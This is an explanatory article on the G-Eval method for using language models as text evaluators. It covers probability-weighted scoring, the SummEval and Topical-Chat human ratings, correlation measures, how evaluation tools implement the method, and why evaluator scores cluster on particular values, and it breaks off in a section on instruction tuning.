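# G-Eval: reasoning steps, averaged scores and agreement with human raters

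## What is an LLM evaluator, and how is its agreement with people measured?

An LLM evaluator, or LLM judge, is a large language model (LLM) prompted to rate or compare pieces of text. Researchers use LLM evaluators instead of paying people to grade text such as summaries or chatbot replies. Liu, Iter and colleagues introduced one such method, G-Eval, in *G-EVAL* (2023). Its final grade is an average over the grades the model might have given, whereas a simpler evaluator reports the single grade it printed. Whether that average is closer to human opinion depends partly on how one measures closeness, and results from the usual measures differ more than one might expect.

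### Why counting shared words falls short

Generated text is hard to grade automatically because it has no single right answer. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of a news summary, which should pick out the key information, stay faithful to the article and read well. Many different wordings can do that, but older automatic scores still compare wording. ROUGE, the usual one for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a generated summary shares with a reference summary. It therefore gives low scores to good summaries in different words and can give high scores to poor ones that reuse the reference's phrases.

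This problem is worse in dialogue, because almost any remark allows many sensible replies. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) built a deliberately useless reply by joining the ten most common tokens in a dialogue dataset. It scored 3.6 points higher than a trained dialogue model on F-1, another word-overlap score.

### Asking a model for a rating

The alternative is to tell a language model what to look for and ask it for a score. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, divide such a prompt into four parts: a description of the task, a definition of the quality to rate, the text itself, and a closing line that asks for the rating. The first three parts read much like instructions for a human rater. This method doesn't require a reference summary. The scale is typically 1 to 5, though some researchers use 1 to 10 or 0 to 100, and others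 instead ask the model which of two texts is better.

Much of the appeal of LLM evaluators is their low cost. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) reports that rating 1,600 summaries cost about 3.20 US dollars, and estimates that human rating costs 10 to 20 times as much.

### How the number comes out

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a digit. At each step it computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and turns these into probabilities:

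$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. If the prompt ends with "Coherence:" and asks only for a score, nearly all the probability should fall on the digits 1 to 5. The score distribution for the text being evaluated is those five probabilities, rescaled to sum to one if other tokens received some of the probability.

The middle column shows the model's score distribution for an invented summary at temperature 1. The columns beside it show the distributions that the same raw scores produce at a lower and a higher temperature.

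| Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Mean | 3.32 | 3.33 | 3.24 |

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, the mode of the distribution, which here is 3 in all three columns. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 it would print a 3 half the time and a 4 about a third of the time. A low temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn, and a temperature of 0 is in effect greedy decoding. A high temperature spreads the draws more evenly across the tokens.

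The mean weights each score by its probability. At temperature 1 that gives

$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.08 \times 2 + 0.50 \times 3 + 0.35 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 5 = 3.33$$

The mean reflects the fact that this model assigned a much higher probability to 4 than to 2, which greedy decoding ignores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares evaluators using the mode with evaluators using the mean, with probabilities taken at temperature 1. Computing the mean exactly requires the token probabilities. Some providers do not release them, so users can only estimate the mean by sampling the same prompt many times and averaging the answers.

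### The human ratings

Researchers test an evaluator by having it rate texts that people have already rated, then computing how well the two sets of ratings correlate. This is called meta-evaluation. Work on G-Eval regularly uses the same two collections of human ratings.

SummEval is the larger. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, picked 100 news articles at random from the CNN/DailyMail collection and gathered summaries of each from 16 summarization systems, which makes 1,600 summaries. Raters scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

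- coherence, meaning how well the sentences build into an organized whole
- consistency, meaning whether the source article supports every statement
- fluency, the quality of the individual sentences
- relevance, the selection of important content.

Five crowd workers and three experts rated each summary. When Fabbri and colleagues averaged the scores within each group, the correlation between crowd and experts was close to zero. They used only the expert ratings to test automatic metrics. The experts did not agree especially well with each other at first either, with an agreement coefficient of 0.41 (1 would be perfect) after the first round. It rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they revisited large disagreements and could see each other's scores. Some of that rise must have come from experts moving their scores towards their colleagues', a risk that Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge.

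It is also unclear whether raters can keep four qualities apart. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summarization metrics across languages, dropped fluency and relevance because annotators in the same team's earlier trials barely agreed when using the four-part scheme.

An average of three whole-number ratings can take only 13 values between 1 and 5, so the human scores also contain ties. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) put the share of ties at 67% for consistency, 53% for fluency, 13% for relevance and 10% for coherence. Ties are common for consistency because most of the systems averaged above 4.8 out of 5 on it. An evaluator's correlation with human consistency scores therefore depends on how it scores the minority of summaries that are flawed.

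The second collection, usually called Topical-Chat after the conversations it draws on, comes from Mehri and Eskenazi. They took 60 dialogue contexts and collected six next replies to each, 360 in all. Four came from one trained model under different decoding settings, one was the original human reply, and one was a new reply written by a person. Three dialogue researchers from a pool of six rated each reply. Work on G-Eval uses four of the rated qualities, slightly renamed: naturalness, coherence (whether the reply fits the conversation), engagingness and groundedness (whether it uses the fact supplied with the conversation). Raters scored the first three from 1 to 3 and groundedness as 0 or 1.

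Pairs of raters correlated at about 0.49 for naturalness and 0.71 for groundedness. These figures are a rough reference for an evaluator's results, but an average of three raters is steadier than any one of them, so an evaluator could correlate better with the average than one rater does with another. The replies also differ a lot in quality. On a separate 1 to 5 rating of overall quality, the human-written replies averaged 4.25 and 4.80, while the model's replies averaged no more than 2.76 under any of its four settings. A fair part of an evaluator's correlation could probably come just from telling the human replies from the model's.

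### The measures of agreement

Write $x_i$ for the evaluator's score on text $i$, $z_i$ for the average human rating, and $n$ for the number of texts. Pearson's r measures how close the points $(x_i, z_i)$ lie to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(z_i - \bar{z})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (z_i - \bar{z})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. A few extreme points can dominate it. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a paper on testing translation metrics, reports that adding a single far-off point to a noisy toy dataset gave a Pearson correlation of 0.99, while Kendall's tau was 0.82.

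Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks. One sorts the texts by each set of scores, replaces every score by its position, and gives tied texts the average of the positions they share. If there are no ties at all, this reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of text $i$. With ties the shortcut gives wrong values, and one has to go back to Pearson's formula on the ranks.

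Kendall's tau works on pairs of texts. A pair is concordant if the evaluator and the humans put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs, the original version, tau-a, divides $C - D$ by the number of all pairs, $n(n-1)/2$. Any tie then keeps the coefficient below 1, even when the two sets of scores are identical. The usual correction is tau-b:

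$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_x)(C + D + T_z)}}$$

$T_x$ counts the pairs that only the evaluator ties, and $T_z$ the pairs that only the humans tie. Pairs that both the evaluator and the humans tie are not counted.

Pairwise accuracy is the simplest of the four, and it suits data in which people have said which of two texts they prefer. Wang and colleagues give the evaluator 1 point for scoring the preferred text higher, 0 for scoring it lower and 0.5 for a tie, then average over the pairs. (Deutsch and colleagues propose a different version for data where human ties are trustworthy: a tie counts as fully right if the humans tied the pair too, and as wrong otherwise.)

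None of these measures detects whether an evaluator's scores are consistently higher or lower than people's. An evaluator that scores every text exactly one point higher than people do still gets a perfect result on all of them.

The treatment of ties is where they part ways. Suppose people rate four summaries 2.0, 3.0, 3.3 and 4.7. Three invented evaluators agree about the best and the worst and differ only on the middle two:

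| Evaluator's scores | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau-b | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 (right order) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2, 4, 3, 5 (wrong order) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 5 (tie) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

An evaluator that cannot tell the middle two summaries apart and guesses their order will land in the first row half the time and the second row half the time, for an average tau-b of 0.83. If it gave both summaries the same score instead, its tau-b would be 0.91, even though it would be no better at telling them apart. Spearman's rho is also higher for the tie, but by a smaller margin (0.95, compared with 0.90 for guessing). Pairwise accuracy, with half credit for ties, is 0.92 in both cases. An evaluator that gives coarse whole-number scores can therefore get a higher tau-b than one that gives finer scores and judges text at least as well, which makes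 G-Eval's own results harder to interpret.

### Over the whole dataset, or one article at a time

Each of the three correlation coefficients can be computed in more than one way on the same ratings. One way is to pool all 1,600 SummEval summaries into a single calculation. Another is to compute the coefficient separately for each of the 100 articles, using its 16 summaries, and then average the 100 results.

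Pooling compares summaries of different articles as well as summaries of the same one. An evaluator that is harsh on all summaries of long articles, for example, will therefore show lower agreement with people. The within-article calculation is unaffected by such shifts because it compares only summaries of the same source, which is closer to what someone choosing between systems wants to know.

Pooling all the outputs can give a very different correlation from computing it within each context or document and averaging. Chiang and Lee had ChatGPT rate the groundedness of the Topical-Chat replies with a G-Eval-style prompt. Pearson's r was 0.31 over the pooled replies and 0.69 when computed within each dialogue context and averaged. Papers sometimes differ in which method they use. Liu and colleagues report within-article rho and tau for SummEval, whereas Chiang and Lee's main results use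 a pooled Pearson's r and a within-document Kendall's tau.

Another method is to average each system's scores over all articles first and then correlate the 16 averages. This cancels out much of the noise in individual ratings and usually produces higher correlations. Fabbri and colleagues computed Kendall's tau this way and got 0.53 between ROUGE-1, the single-word version of ROUGE, and human ratings of consistency. Liu and colleagues give a within-article figure of 0.13 for the same metric and quality. (The two figures are not perfectly comparable, since Fabbri and colleagues gave ROUGE eleven reference summaries per article.) Gao and colleagues ranked 32 automatic metrics on SummEval by twelve combinations of coefficient and grouping. No two combinations produced the same ranking, and the rankings differed more when the grouping differed.

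Small groups can also produce undefined correlations. If an evaluator gives all six replies in a dialogue context the same score, the formula divides by zero. Researchers usually leave such groups out of the average, which can make it misleading. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded a translation metric's fine-grained scores into a few buckets, its average correlation rose by a wide margin, because many of the hardest groups had become all ties and dropped out of the calculation.

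## How does G-Eval produce a score?

G-Eval scores one text on one quality at a time. In an example from Liu and colleagues, it scores a summary of a football story for coherence and gives it 2.59.

### Writing the evaluation steps

G-Eval starts with a task introduction and an evaluation criterion, which a person writes before the model sees any summary. In the introduction, the person tells the model that it will receive a summary of a news article and must rate it on one metric. For coherence, the criterion includes the scale, 1 to 5, a definition ("the collective quality of all sentences"), and a few lines requiring a well-organized summary and not just a heap of related facts.

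The person then adds the line "Evaluation Steps:" and lets the model continue from there. For coherence it wrote three steps, which amount to this:

1. Read the article and identify its main topic and key points.
2. Compare the summary with the article, checking whether it covers those points and presents them in a clear and logical order.
3. Assign a score from 1 to 5.

Liu and colleagues call this "auto chain-of-thought". They use it because a short definition is not enough guidance for some criteria, and writing detailed steps by hand for every new task takes time.

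The steps do not always fit the criterion or the rest of the prompt. Half of the second coherence step is about covering the key points, which SummEval's raters scored under relevance. For engagingness in Topical-Chat, the last step is to explain the rating briefly, but the form at the end of the prompt allows only a score.

### Scoring the summary

For each summary, the evaluator receives one prompt made up of the task introduction, the criterion, the evaluation steps, the article, the summary and a form. The form is headed "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY):" and has one line to complete, "- Coherence:".

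In the example, the article reports that Paul Merson has restarted a row with Andros Townsend, after Townsend came on for Tottenham with seven minutes left in a 0-0 draw with Burnley. The summary opens with Merson coming on instead of Townsend. That is a factual error, but SummEval counts it against consistency, which G-Eval scores with a separate prompt.

A simpler evaluator would report the digit that the model prints after "Coherence:". Liu and colleagues saw two faults in doing so:

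- On some tasks one digit dominates, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. The scores then vary little, which may lower their correlation with human ratings.
- Models usually print whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. Many texts therefore tie, and the scores miss small differences in quality.

Their remedy was to average over all the scores the model might have printed. If the allowed scores are $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and the model gives score $s_i$ the probability $p(s_i)$, then

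$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i) \times s_i$$

This assumes that the probabilities of the allowed scores add up to one. If the five digits had only 0.90 of the probability between them, a text with a true mean of 3 would get 2.7, for reasons unrelated to its quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore gives a version of the formula that divides by the total:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i} p(s_i) \times s_i}{\sum_{i} p(s_i)}$$

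Here is an invented distribution that would produce the example's score. Suppose the model gives the scores 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.10, 0.35, 0.42, 0.12 and 0.01. Then

$$0.10 \times 1 + 0.35 \times 2 + 0.42 \times 3 + 0.12 \times 4 + 0.01 \times 5 = 2.59$$

Greedy decoding would print a 3 for the same summary.

### Why Liu and colleagues sampled GPT-4 20 times

Liu and colleagues ran G-Eval on two of OpenAI's models. They could obtain token probabilities from GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), so one call was enough for each quality of each summary. They set its temperature to 0 to make the output more repeatable. The average has to use the probabilities from before that setting is applied, because at temperature 0 it would equal the most likely score.

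OpenAI did not release token probabilities for GPT-4 at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each prompt and estimated each score's probability as the share of answers that gave it. If 9 of the 20 answers were a 3, for example, they would estimate $p(3)$ as 0.45. They sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They also set top_p, which can exclude unlikely tokens, to 1, so that it excluded none.

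Microsoft's developer guide *Evaluating the performance of LLM summarization prompts* gives G-Eval's temperature as 2, but the G-Eval paper gives 1. Anyone who copies the method with the higher temperature will usually get an average score closer to the middle of the scale.

An average of 20 whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.05, so the 2.59 in the example can't come from a full set of 20 GPT-4 answers. It must come from token probabilities or from fewer than 20 usable answers.

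Sampling also adds up. SummEval has 1,600 summaries and four qualities, which makes 6,400 prompts and 128,000 sampled scores.

### The "chain of thought" is a checklist

G-Eval's "chain of thought" is the list of evaluation steps, which the model writes once per criterion, so all of SummEval needs only four lists. The model writes them from the task introduction and the criterion, without seeing any article or summary. In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, a model instead writes out its reasoning about a question before answering it.

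The evaluator scores a summary without writing any reasoning about it. The first coherence step is to identify the article's main topic, but the form has no space to write the topic down. The evaluator therefore has to make any comparison between article and summary internally, before it produces the digit.

Chiang and Lee describe the procedure in the same way. They add that the generated steps often just paraphrase the criterion and the instructions, so they may give the evaluator little new information. Liu and colleagues suggest that the chain of thought can also help to explain the results. The steps show a reader what the evaluator was supposed to check, but they can't explain why one summary scored 2.59 and another 4, because every summary gets the same steps.

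Some later work uses the name "G-Eval" for prompts that, unlike the 2023 method, ask for reasoning about each text. *AXIS* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in time series, uses a prompt containing the phrase "G-Eval methodology with chain-of-thought reasoning". The evaluator must write a comparison of the response with an expected answer before giving a score. The final score is again a probability-weighted average, but the probabilities now depend on what the model wrote in its comparison.

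### The averaging is not self-consistency

G-Eval with GPT-4 sends the same prompt many times and combines the answers, so it is easily confused with self-consistency. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced that method for questions with a correct answer, such as arithmetic problems.

Their prompt contains a few worked examples, each with written reasoning followed by an answer. The model then writes 40 solutions to the new question, with enough randomness in the sampling that the reasoning differs from one to the next. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and picks the most common one:

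$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer of solution $i$, $m$ is the number of solutions, and $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if that answer equals $a$ and 0 otherwise. The idea is that correct solutions tend to reach the same answer by different routes, while wrong ones contain different mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

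A mean would make no sense there. If three solutions end in 18, 18 and 24, the vote returns 18, while the mean is 20, which none of them reached. Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried giving more weight to solutions to which the model gave a higher probability for their length. This scored 74.1%, about the same as the plain vote, and it still picks one of the sampled answers. Ratings are different because they have an order, so a summary's score can at least meaningfully fall between 3 and 4.

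| | Self-consistency | G-Eval with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | worked examples and a question | task introduction, criterion, evaluation steps, article, summary and form |
| Each sample contains | reasoning about the question, then an answer | a score only |
| Number of samples | 40 | 20 |
| Temperature | 0.5 or 0.7 | 1 |
| Combined by | majority vote | mean |
| Result | always one of the sampled answers | can fall between two scores |

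A vote and a mean can also rank texts differently. Suppose an evaluator gives three summaries these 20 scores each (the numbers are invented):

| Summary | Sampled scores | Vote | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | twelve 3s, eight 4s | 3 | 3.40 |
| B | twelve 3s, eight 2s | 3 | 2.60 |
| C | nine 4s, six 3s, five 2s | 4 | 3.20 |

The vote gives A and B the same score, although the evaluator's scores leaned upwards for A and downwards for B. It also ranks C above A, and the mean reverses that order. *TrustJudge* (2025), a paper on inconsistent LLM judges, notes that taking the mode discards information about the rest of the distribution and that the mean keeps more of it. The vote and the mean are equal or nearly equal when almost all the samples agree, or when the scores spread evenly on both sides of the most common one.

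A vote and a mean differ most when there are only two possible verdicts. Kiln's *Evaluate the quality of your models/tasks using state of the art evals*, a guide to an evaluation tool, gives the example of a model with a 51% chance of passing a test and a 49% chance of failing it. A vote over enough samples would normally return a pass. The mean is 0.51 if a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0.

Some papers use the term "self-consistency" more loosely. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a paper on forecasting, the researchers asked a model the same yes-or-no question 10 times and took the share of yes answers as the probability of the event. They call this self-consistency and cite Wang, Wei and colleagues, but the method averages the answers instead of taking a vote.

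In some of their experiments, Chiang and Lee had ChatGPT write an analysis of the text before each of 20 ratings, then averaged the ratings. This combines the sampled reasoning of self-consistency with the averaging of G-Eval.

### How G-Eval compared with older metrics in 2023

Liu and colleagues reported that G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings on SummEval. The best earlier metric in their comparison, UniEval, had 0.474. UniEval is a T5 language model trained to answer questions about a text's quality. GPTScore, also in the comparison, scores a summary by the probability that a large language model assigns to it, given the article and an instruction, rather than by prompting the model for a rating.

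| Spearman's rho on SummEval | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.326 | 0.192 |
| GPTScore | 0.434 | 0.449 | 0.403 | 0.381 | 0.417 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 |

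About half of G-Eval's lead over UniEval came from relevance. On coherence the two were practically level.

The choice of model probably accounts for much of G-Eval's lead. GPTScore and the GPT-3.5 version of G-Eval both ran on text-davinci-003. GPTScore had a slightly higher average, though G-Eval was slightly ahead on three of the four qualities. G-Eval overtook UniEval only with GPT-4.

The often-quoted average of 0.514 for G-Eval with GPT-4 is an error. The four results printed beside it average 0.536. Liu and colleagues reported 0.455 for fluency in their May 2023 version and 0.506 in the published paper, but even with the older figure the average would be 0.523. G-Eval with GPT-4 is ahead of UniEval on any of these averages, so the ranking isn't in doubt.

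Chiang and Lee could not reproduce the paper's correlations either, even with the GPT-4 answers and code that Liu and colleagues had released. For relevance, they calculated a Kendall's tau of 0.409, against 0.433 in the paper. For fluency, they got 0.457, against 0.378 in the paper's May version. The published version has 0.455, so a correction between the two versions may explain the difference.

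They also found that the released fluency answers came from a prompt without evaluation steps, unlike the answers for the other three qualities. The released prompt asked for a fluency score from 1 to 3, while the human raters had used a scale from 1 to 5 and different criteria.

Microsoft, where Liu and colleagues worked, later tested its own version of G-Eval on SummEval, with more general prompts and a new program for reading the scores. The average correlation with human ratings was 0.516 with one variant of GPT-4 and 0.496 with another. The correlations for single qualities differed more from the paper's than the average did. With the first variant, fluency was 0.540 and coherence was 0.514, well below the paper's 0.582 for coherence. Overall agreement therefore seems fairly repeatable, but agreement on single qualities is less so.

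On Topical-Chat, the average Spearman correlation was 0.588 with GPT-4 and 0.585 with GPT-3.5, against 0.417 for UniEval. The lead is much smaller in Pearson's r, at 0.575 against 0.552. (The caption in the paper names the wrong coefficients, as Chiang and Lee noticed. The column headings and the text both indicate Pearson and Spearman.)

QAGS, the third collection, tests whether evaluators can detect factual errors in summaries from two news datasets. Unlike the others, its prompt asks whether the summary contains a factual inconsistency, and has no list of evaluation steps and no 1 to 5 scale. The average Spearman correlation was 0.611 for GPT-4, 0.575 for UniEval and 0.461 for GPT-3.5.

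### How current software implements it

Developers now mostly use G-Eval through a ready-made function in an evaluation tool. Confident AI, which makes one such tool, says that DeepEval, its product, is used to produce more than 10 million G-Eval scores a day. These tools keep the method's general outline but change parts of it, and the parts they change vary from tool to tool.

One difference is when the model writes the evaluation steps. According to DeepEval's documentation, a user can supply either a criterion or a finished list of steps. With only a criterion, the model writes new steps on every run, which Confident AI says is the usual reason scores change between runs. It recommends starting with a short criterion, inspecting the resulting steps and then keeping them the same for later runs. This is closer to the paper, which uses the same steps for every summary. Promptfoo's documentation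 describes one call to write the steps and another to score the output.

Tools also differ in how they handle written reasoning. Opik, made by the company Comet, stays close to the original form and ends its scoring prompt with "NO TEXT, ONLY SCORE". Kiln's source code instead instructs the evaluator to think step by step about the particular output, following the evaluation steps, before rating it. DeepEval returns a written reason with each score, which the paper's form would not allow.

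The scales have also changed. Opik asks for a whole number from 0 to 10 and divides it by 10, so users see a score between 0 and 1. Confident AI describes G-Eval with the same range and division. Kiln accepts scores from 1 to 5, as well as the verdicts "pass", "fail" and "critical", which it counts as 1, 0 and −1.

To compute the average, Kiln's code finds where the evaluator printed its rating and requests the 10 most probable tokens at that position. It discards any that are not valid ratings, multiplies each remaining rating by its probability, adds the results, and divides by the total probability of the valid ratings. This is the normalized formula given above, except that it covers only the tokens on the list. With five possible ratings, a list of 10 should rarely leave out one probable enough to affect the score.

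The weighting requires token probabilities, and access to them still varies. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to obtain them for up to 20 alternative tokens at each position. But Comet warns in Opik's documentation that newer models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family may not provide them, and that scores can shift when a user switches models. Confident AI noted in an older guide that DeepEval applies the weighting automatically unless the user chooses a custom model. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the weighting as optional. A score labelled "G-Eval" may therefore be an average or a single printed number, depending on the tool and the model.

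## Why do single scores cluster on one value and on whole numbers?

Liu and colleagues complained that one digit often dominates an evaluator's scores, and that models print whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so that many texts tie. "Integer-score bias" is a loose name for all of this, and it runs together three things:

- clustering, when most texts get a score at or near the same value
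- whole numbers, when the evaluator gives no decimals even on request
- ties, when two texts get exactly the same score.

They often occur together, but each can occur without the other two. In this invented example, four evaluators score the same ten texts, listed from worst to best:

| Fault | Scale | Scores | Tied pairs (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering only | 1 to 5 | 3.91, 3.93, 3.94, 3.96, 3.97, 3.98, 4.02, 4.03, 4.05, 4.08 | 0 |
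| Whole numbers only | 1 to 100 | 8, 17, 29, 36, 44, 53, 61, 72, 85, 94 | 0 |
| Ties only | 1 to 5 | 1.4, 1.4, 2.3, 2.3, 3.1, 3.1, 3.8, 3.8, 4.7, 4.7 | 5 |
| All three | 1 to 5 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 22 |

Clustering loses information about the order of the texts only when it gives some of them the same score. The evaluator whose scores all fall between 3.91 and 4.08 still ranks all ten texts correctly. So does the one that gives only whole numbers, because a 100-point scale has room for ten different scores.

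How many pairs tie depends mostly on the clustering. If a share $q_s$ of the texts gets score $s$, then the chance that two random texts tie is about

$$P(\text{tie}) = \sum_s q_s^2$$

An evaluator that spreads whole-number scores evenly over a 5-point scale gives both texts the same score in 20% of pairs. If it gives 80% of the texts the same score, at least 64% of pairs are tied.

### Where the scores pile up

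*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) includes an early histogram of 64,000 scores that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave to summaries on a scale of 1 to 100. Most scores fell between 70 and 100, and the models almost never used the range from 1 to 60. Scores such as 90 and 95 were far more common than neighbours such as 92, with further peaks at 60, 70, 75, 80 and 85. *CBEval* (2024), a study of cognitive biases in language models, found that grades for 1,000 student essays also clustered on multiples of 5, though the most common grade was 65.

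In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a newer model, GPT-5-mini, grade 2,284 of its own answers to math, science, coding and other prompts. On a scale of 0 to 5, it gave 78.9% of them a 5.0, so at least 62% of pairs of answers tied. They also tried awkward ranges, such as 6.2 to 7.2, to see whether the most common score would change with the scale.

Scores from smaller open models cluster as well. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) used five of these models to rate the helpfulness of chatbot replies. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four on translations and other texts. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) used Llama and Qwen models to rate SummEval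 summaries for coherence.

| Evaluator | Texts | Scale | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (Kim and colleagues) | its own answers | 0 to 5 | 5.0 (78.9%) |
| GPT-5-mini (Kim and colleagues) | its own answers | 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 (32.9%) |
| GPT-5-mini (Kim and colleagues) | its own answers | 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 (58.5%) |
| Four of five open models (Asato and colleagues) | chatbot replies | 0 to 4 | 3 |
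| Four open models after tuning (Sato and colleagues) | translations | 0 to 9 | around 8 |
| Llama, 3B and 8B (Fujinuma) | summaries | 2 to 6 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B (Fujinuma) | summaries | 2 to 6 | 2 |

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a paper on clinical scoring, cites several studies in which LLM evaluators avoided the ends of the scale. That can't be a general rule, since GPT-5-mini gave the maximum score most often on the 0 to 5 scale, and Qwen gave the minimum most often on the 2 to 6 scale.

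### Human raters cluster too

*PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI-assisted peer review, compares models with human reviewers who scored papers from 1 to 10. The reviewers gave a 6 in 28.4% of cases, a 5 in 23.8% and a 3 in 13.5%. They gave a 1, 2, 9 or 10 in less than 3% of cases. By the formula above, two randomly chosen human scores would tie about 19% of the time, compared with 10% if reviewers used the scale evenly.

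The models' scores shifted upwards, towards 7 and 8, though only slightly for one model. Qwen gave an 8 about 44% of the time, compared with about 11% for people. At least 26% of pairs of Qwen's scores would tie. People also favoured a few values in this comparison, but Qwen's scores were more concentrated and peaked at a different value.

### Reading only the most probable digit

Some of the clustering comes from greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable digit. If that digit is 3, the score is 3 whether the probability-weighted mean of the possible scores is 2.6 or 3.4. This follows from the arithmetic, so no experiment is needed to show it.

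Greedy decoding doesn't explain why the same digit is the most likely one for so many texts. Fujinuma looked at the raw scores that Qwen models computed for each digit before choosing one. On a scale of 0 to 4, the 3B and 7B models gave 2 the highest raw score on average, whereas the most common human rating was 3. Sato and colleagues sampled ten scores for each translation and averaged them, and even these averages clustered around 8. The preference is therefore present in the score distribution, and greedy decoding makes it more visible.

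### Texts that really are about equally good

An evaluator should give most texts the same score if most of them are equally good. This probably partly explains GPT-5-mini's many 5.0s, since a correct answer to a math problem deserves full marks and many of the answers were correct. SummEval's human ratings of consistency bunch near the top for the same reason.

In two studies, models' scores were distributed differently from human scores for the same texts, which similar quality can't explain. In the helpfulness data that Asato and colleagues used, people gave each score more often than the one below it, and 4 most often, but four of the five models gave most replies a 3. For translations, the distribution of human scores varied between language pairs, but Sato and colleagues found that the tuned models' histograms kept strikingly similar shapes.

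### A preference for particular numbers

Some models favour certain numbers whatever they are rating. Asato and colleagues asked five open models for a random whole number within the range of the rating scale, using several wordings of the request, and averaged the probability of each number over the wordings. Llama and Prometheus (a model trained specifically for evaluation) favoured the highest number, Gemma favoured both ends, and Qwen and Mistral tended towards 1. These preferences changed with the range, and changed considerably when the rating instructions came before the request.

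They then tried to subtract the preference from the model's ratings. With $K$ allowed scores, the correction for score $y$ is

$$B(y) = \log \frac{1}{K} - \log P_{\text{random}}(y)$$

where $P_{\text{random}}(y)$ is the probability of $y$ when the model should be choosing at random. The method adds $\lambda B(y)$ to the raw score of $y$ before the model computes its probabilities, with a strength $\lambda$ tuned on texts that people have rated. If a model picks 5 with probability 0.4 when it should be 0.2, for example, then at $\lambda = 1$ and temperature 1 the correction halves the weight of a 5 relative to an uncorrected score.

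If number preferences distort ratings, removing them should bring the ratings closer to people's. When the preferences were measured by asking for random numbers with the task instructions included, correcting for them raised the average Spearman correlation over the five models from 0.344 to 0.380 for the coherence of summaries, but only from 0.130 to 0.138 for helpfulness. The models had shown little preference for 3 when choosing at random, so the correction made their many 3s even more probable. The cluster at 3 therefore didn't come from a preference that shows up in random numbers.

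Fujinuma kept the five levels of the scale and changed only their numbers. The smaller Qwen models favoured 2 on the scale from 0 to 4, where it is the middle level, and still mostly gave a 2 on the scale from 2 to 6, where it is the worst. Because the summaries had not changed, the digit itself must explain at least part of the preference. The preference was weaker in the 14B model than in the 3B model, but still present. Renumbering also affected agreement with people. The Spearman correlation for Llama 8B was 0.426 on the scale from 3 to 7 and 0.257 on the scale from 2 to 6.

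### Training to follow instructions

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Sato and colleagues suspected that this tuning causes clustering, because other research had found that it makes a model's output less varied. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after tuning and compared the kurtosis of the scores. Kurtosis measures how sharply a distribution peaks (strictly, how much of its spread comes from rare values far from the mean). In the version they used, a bell curve has a kurtosis of 0.

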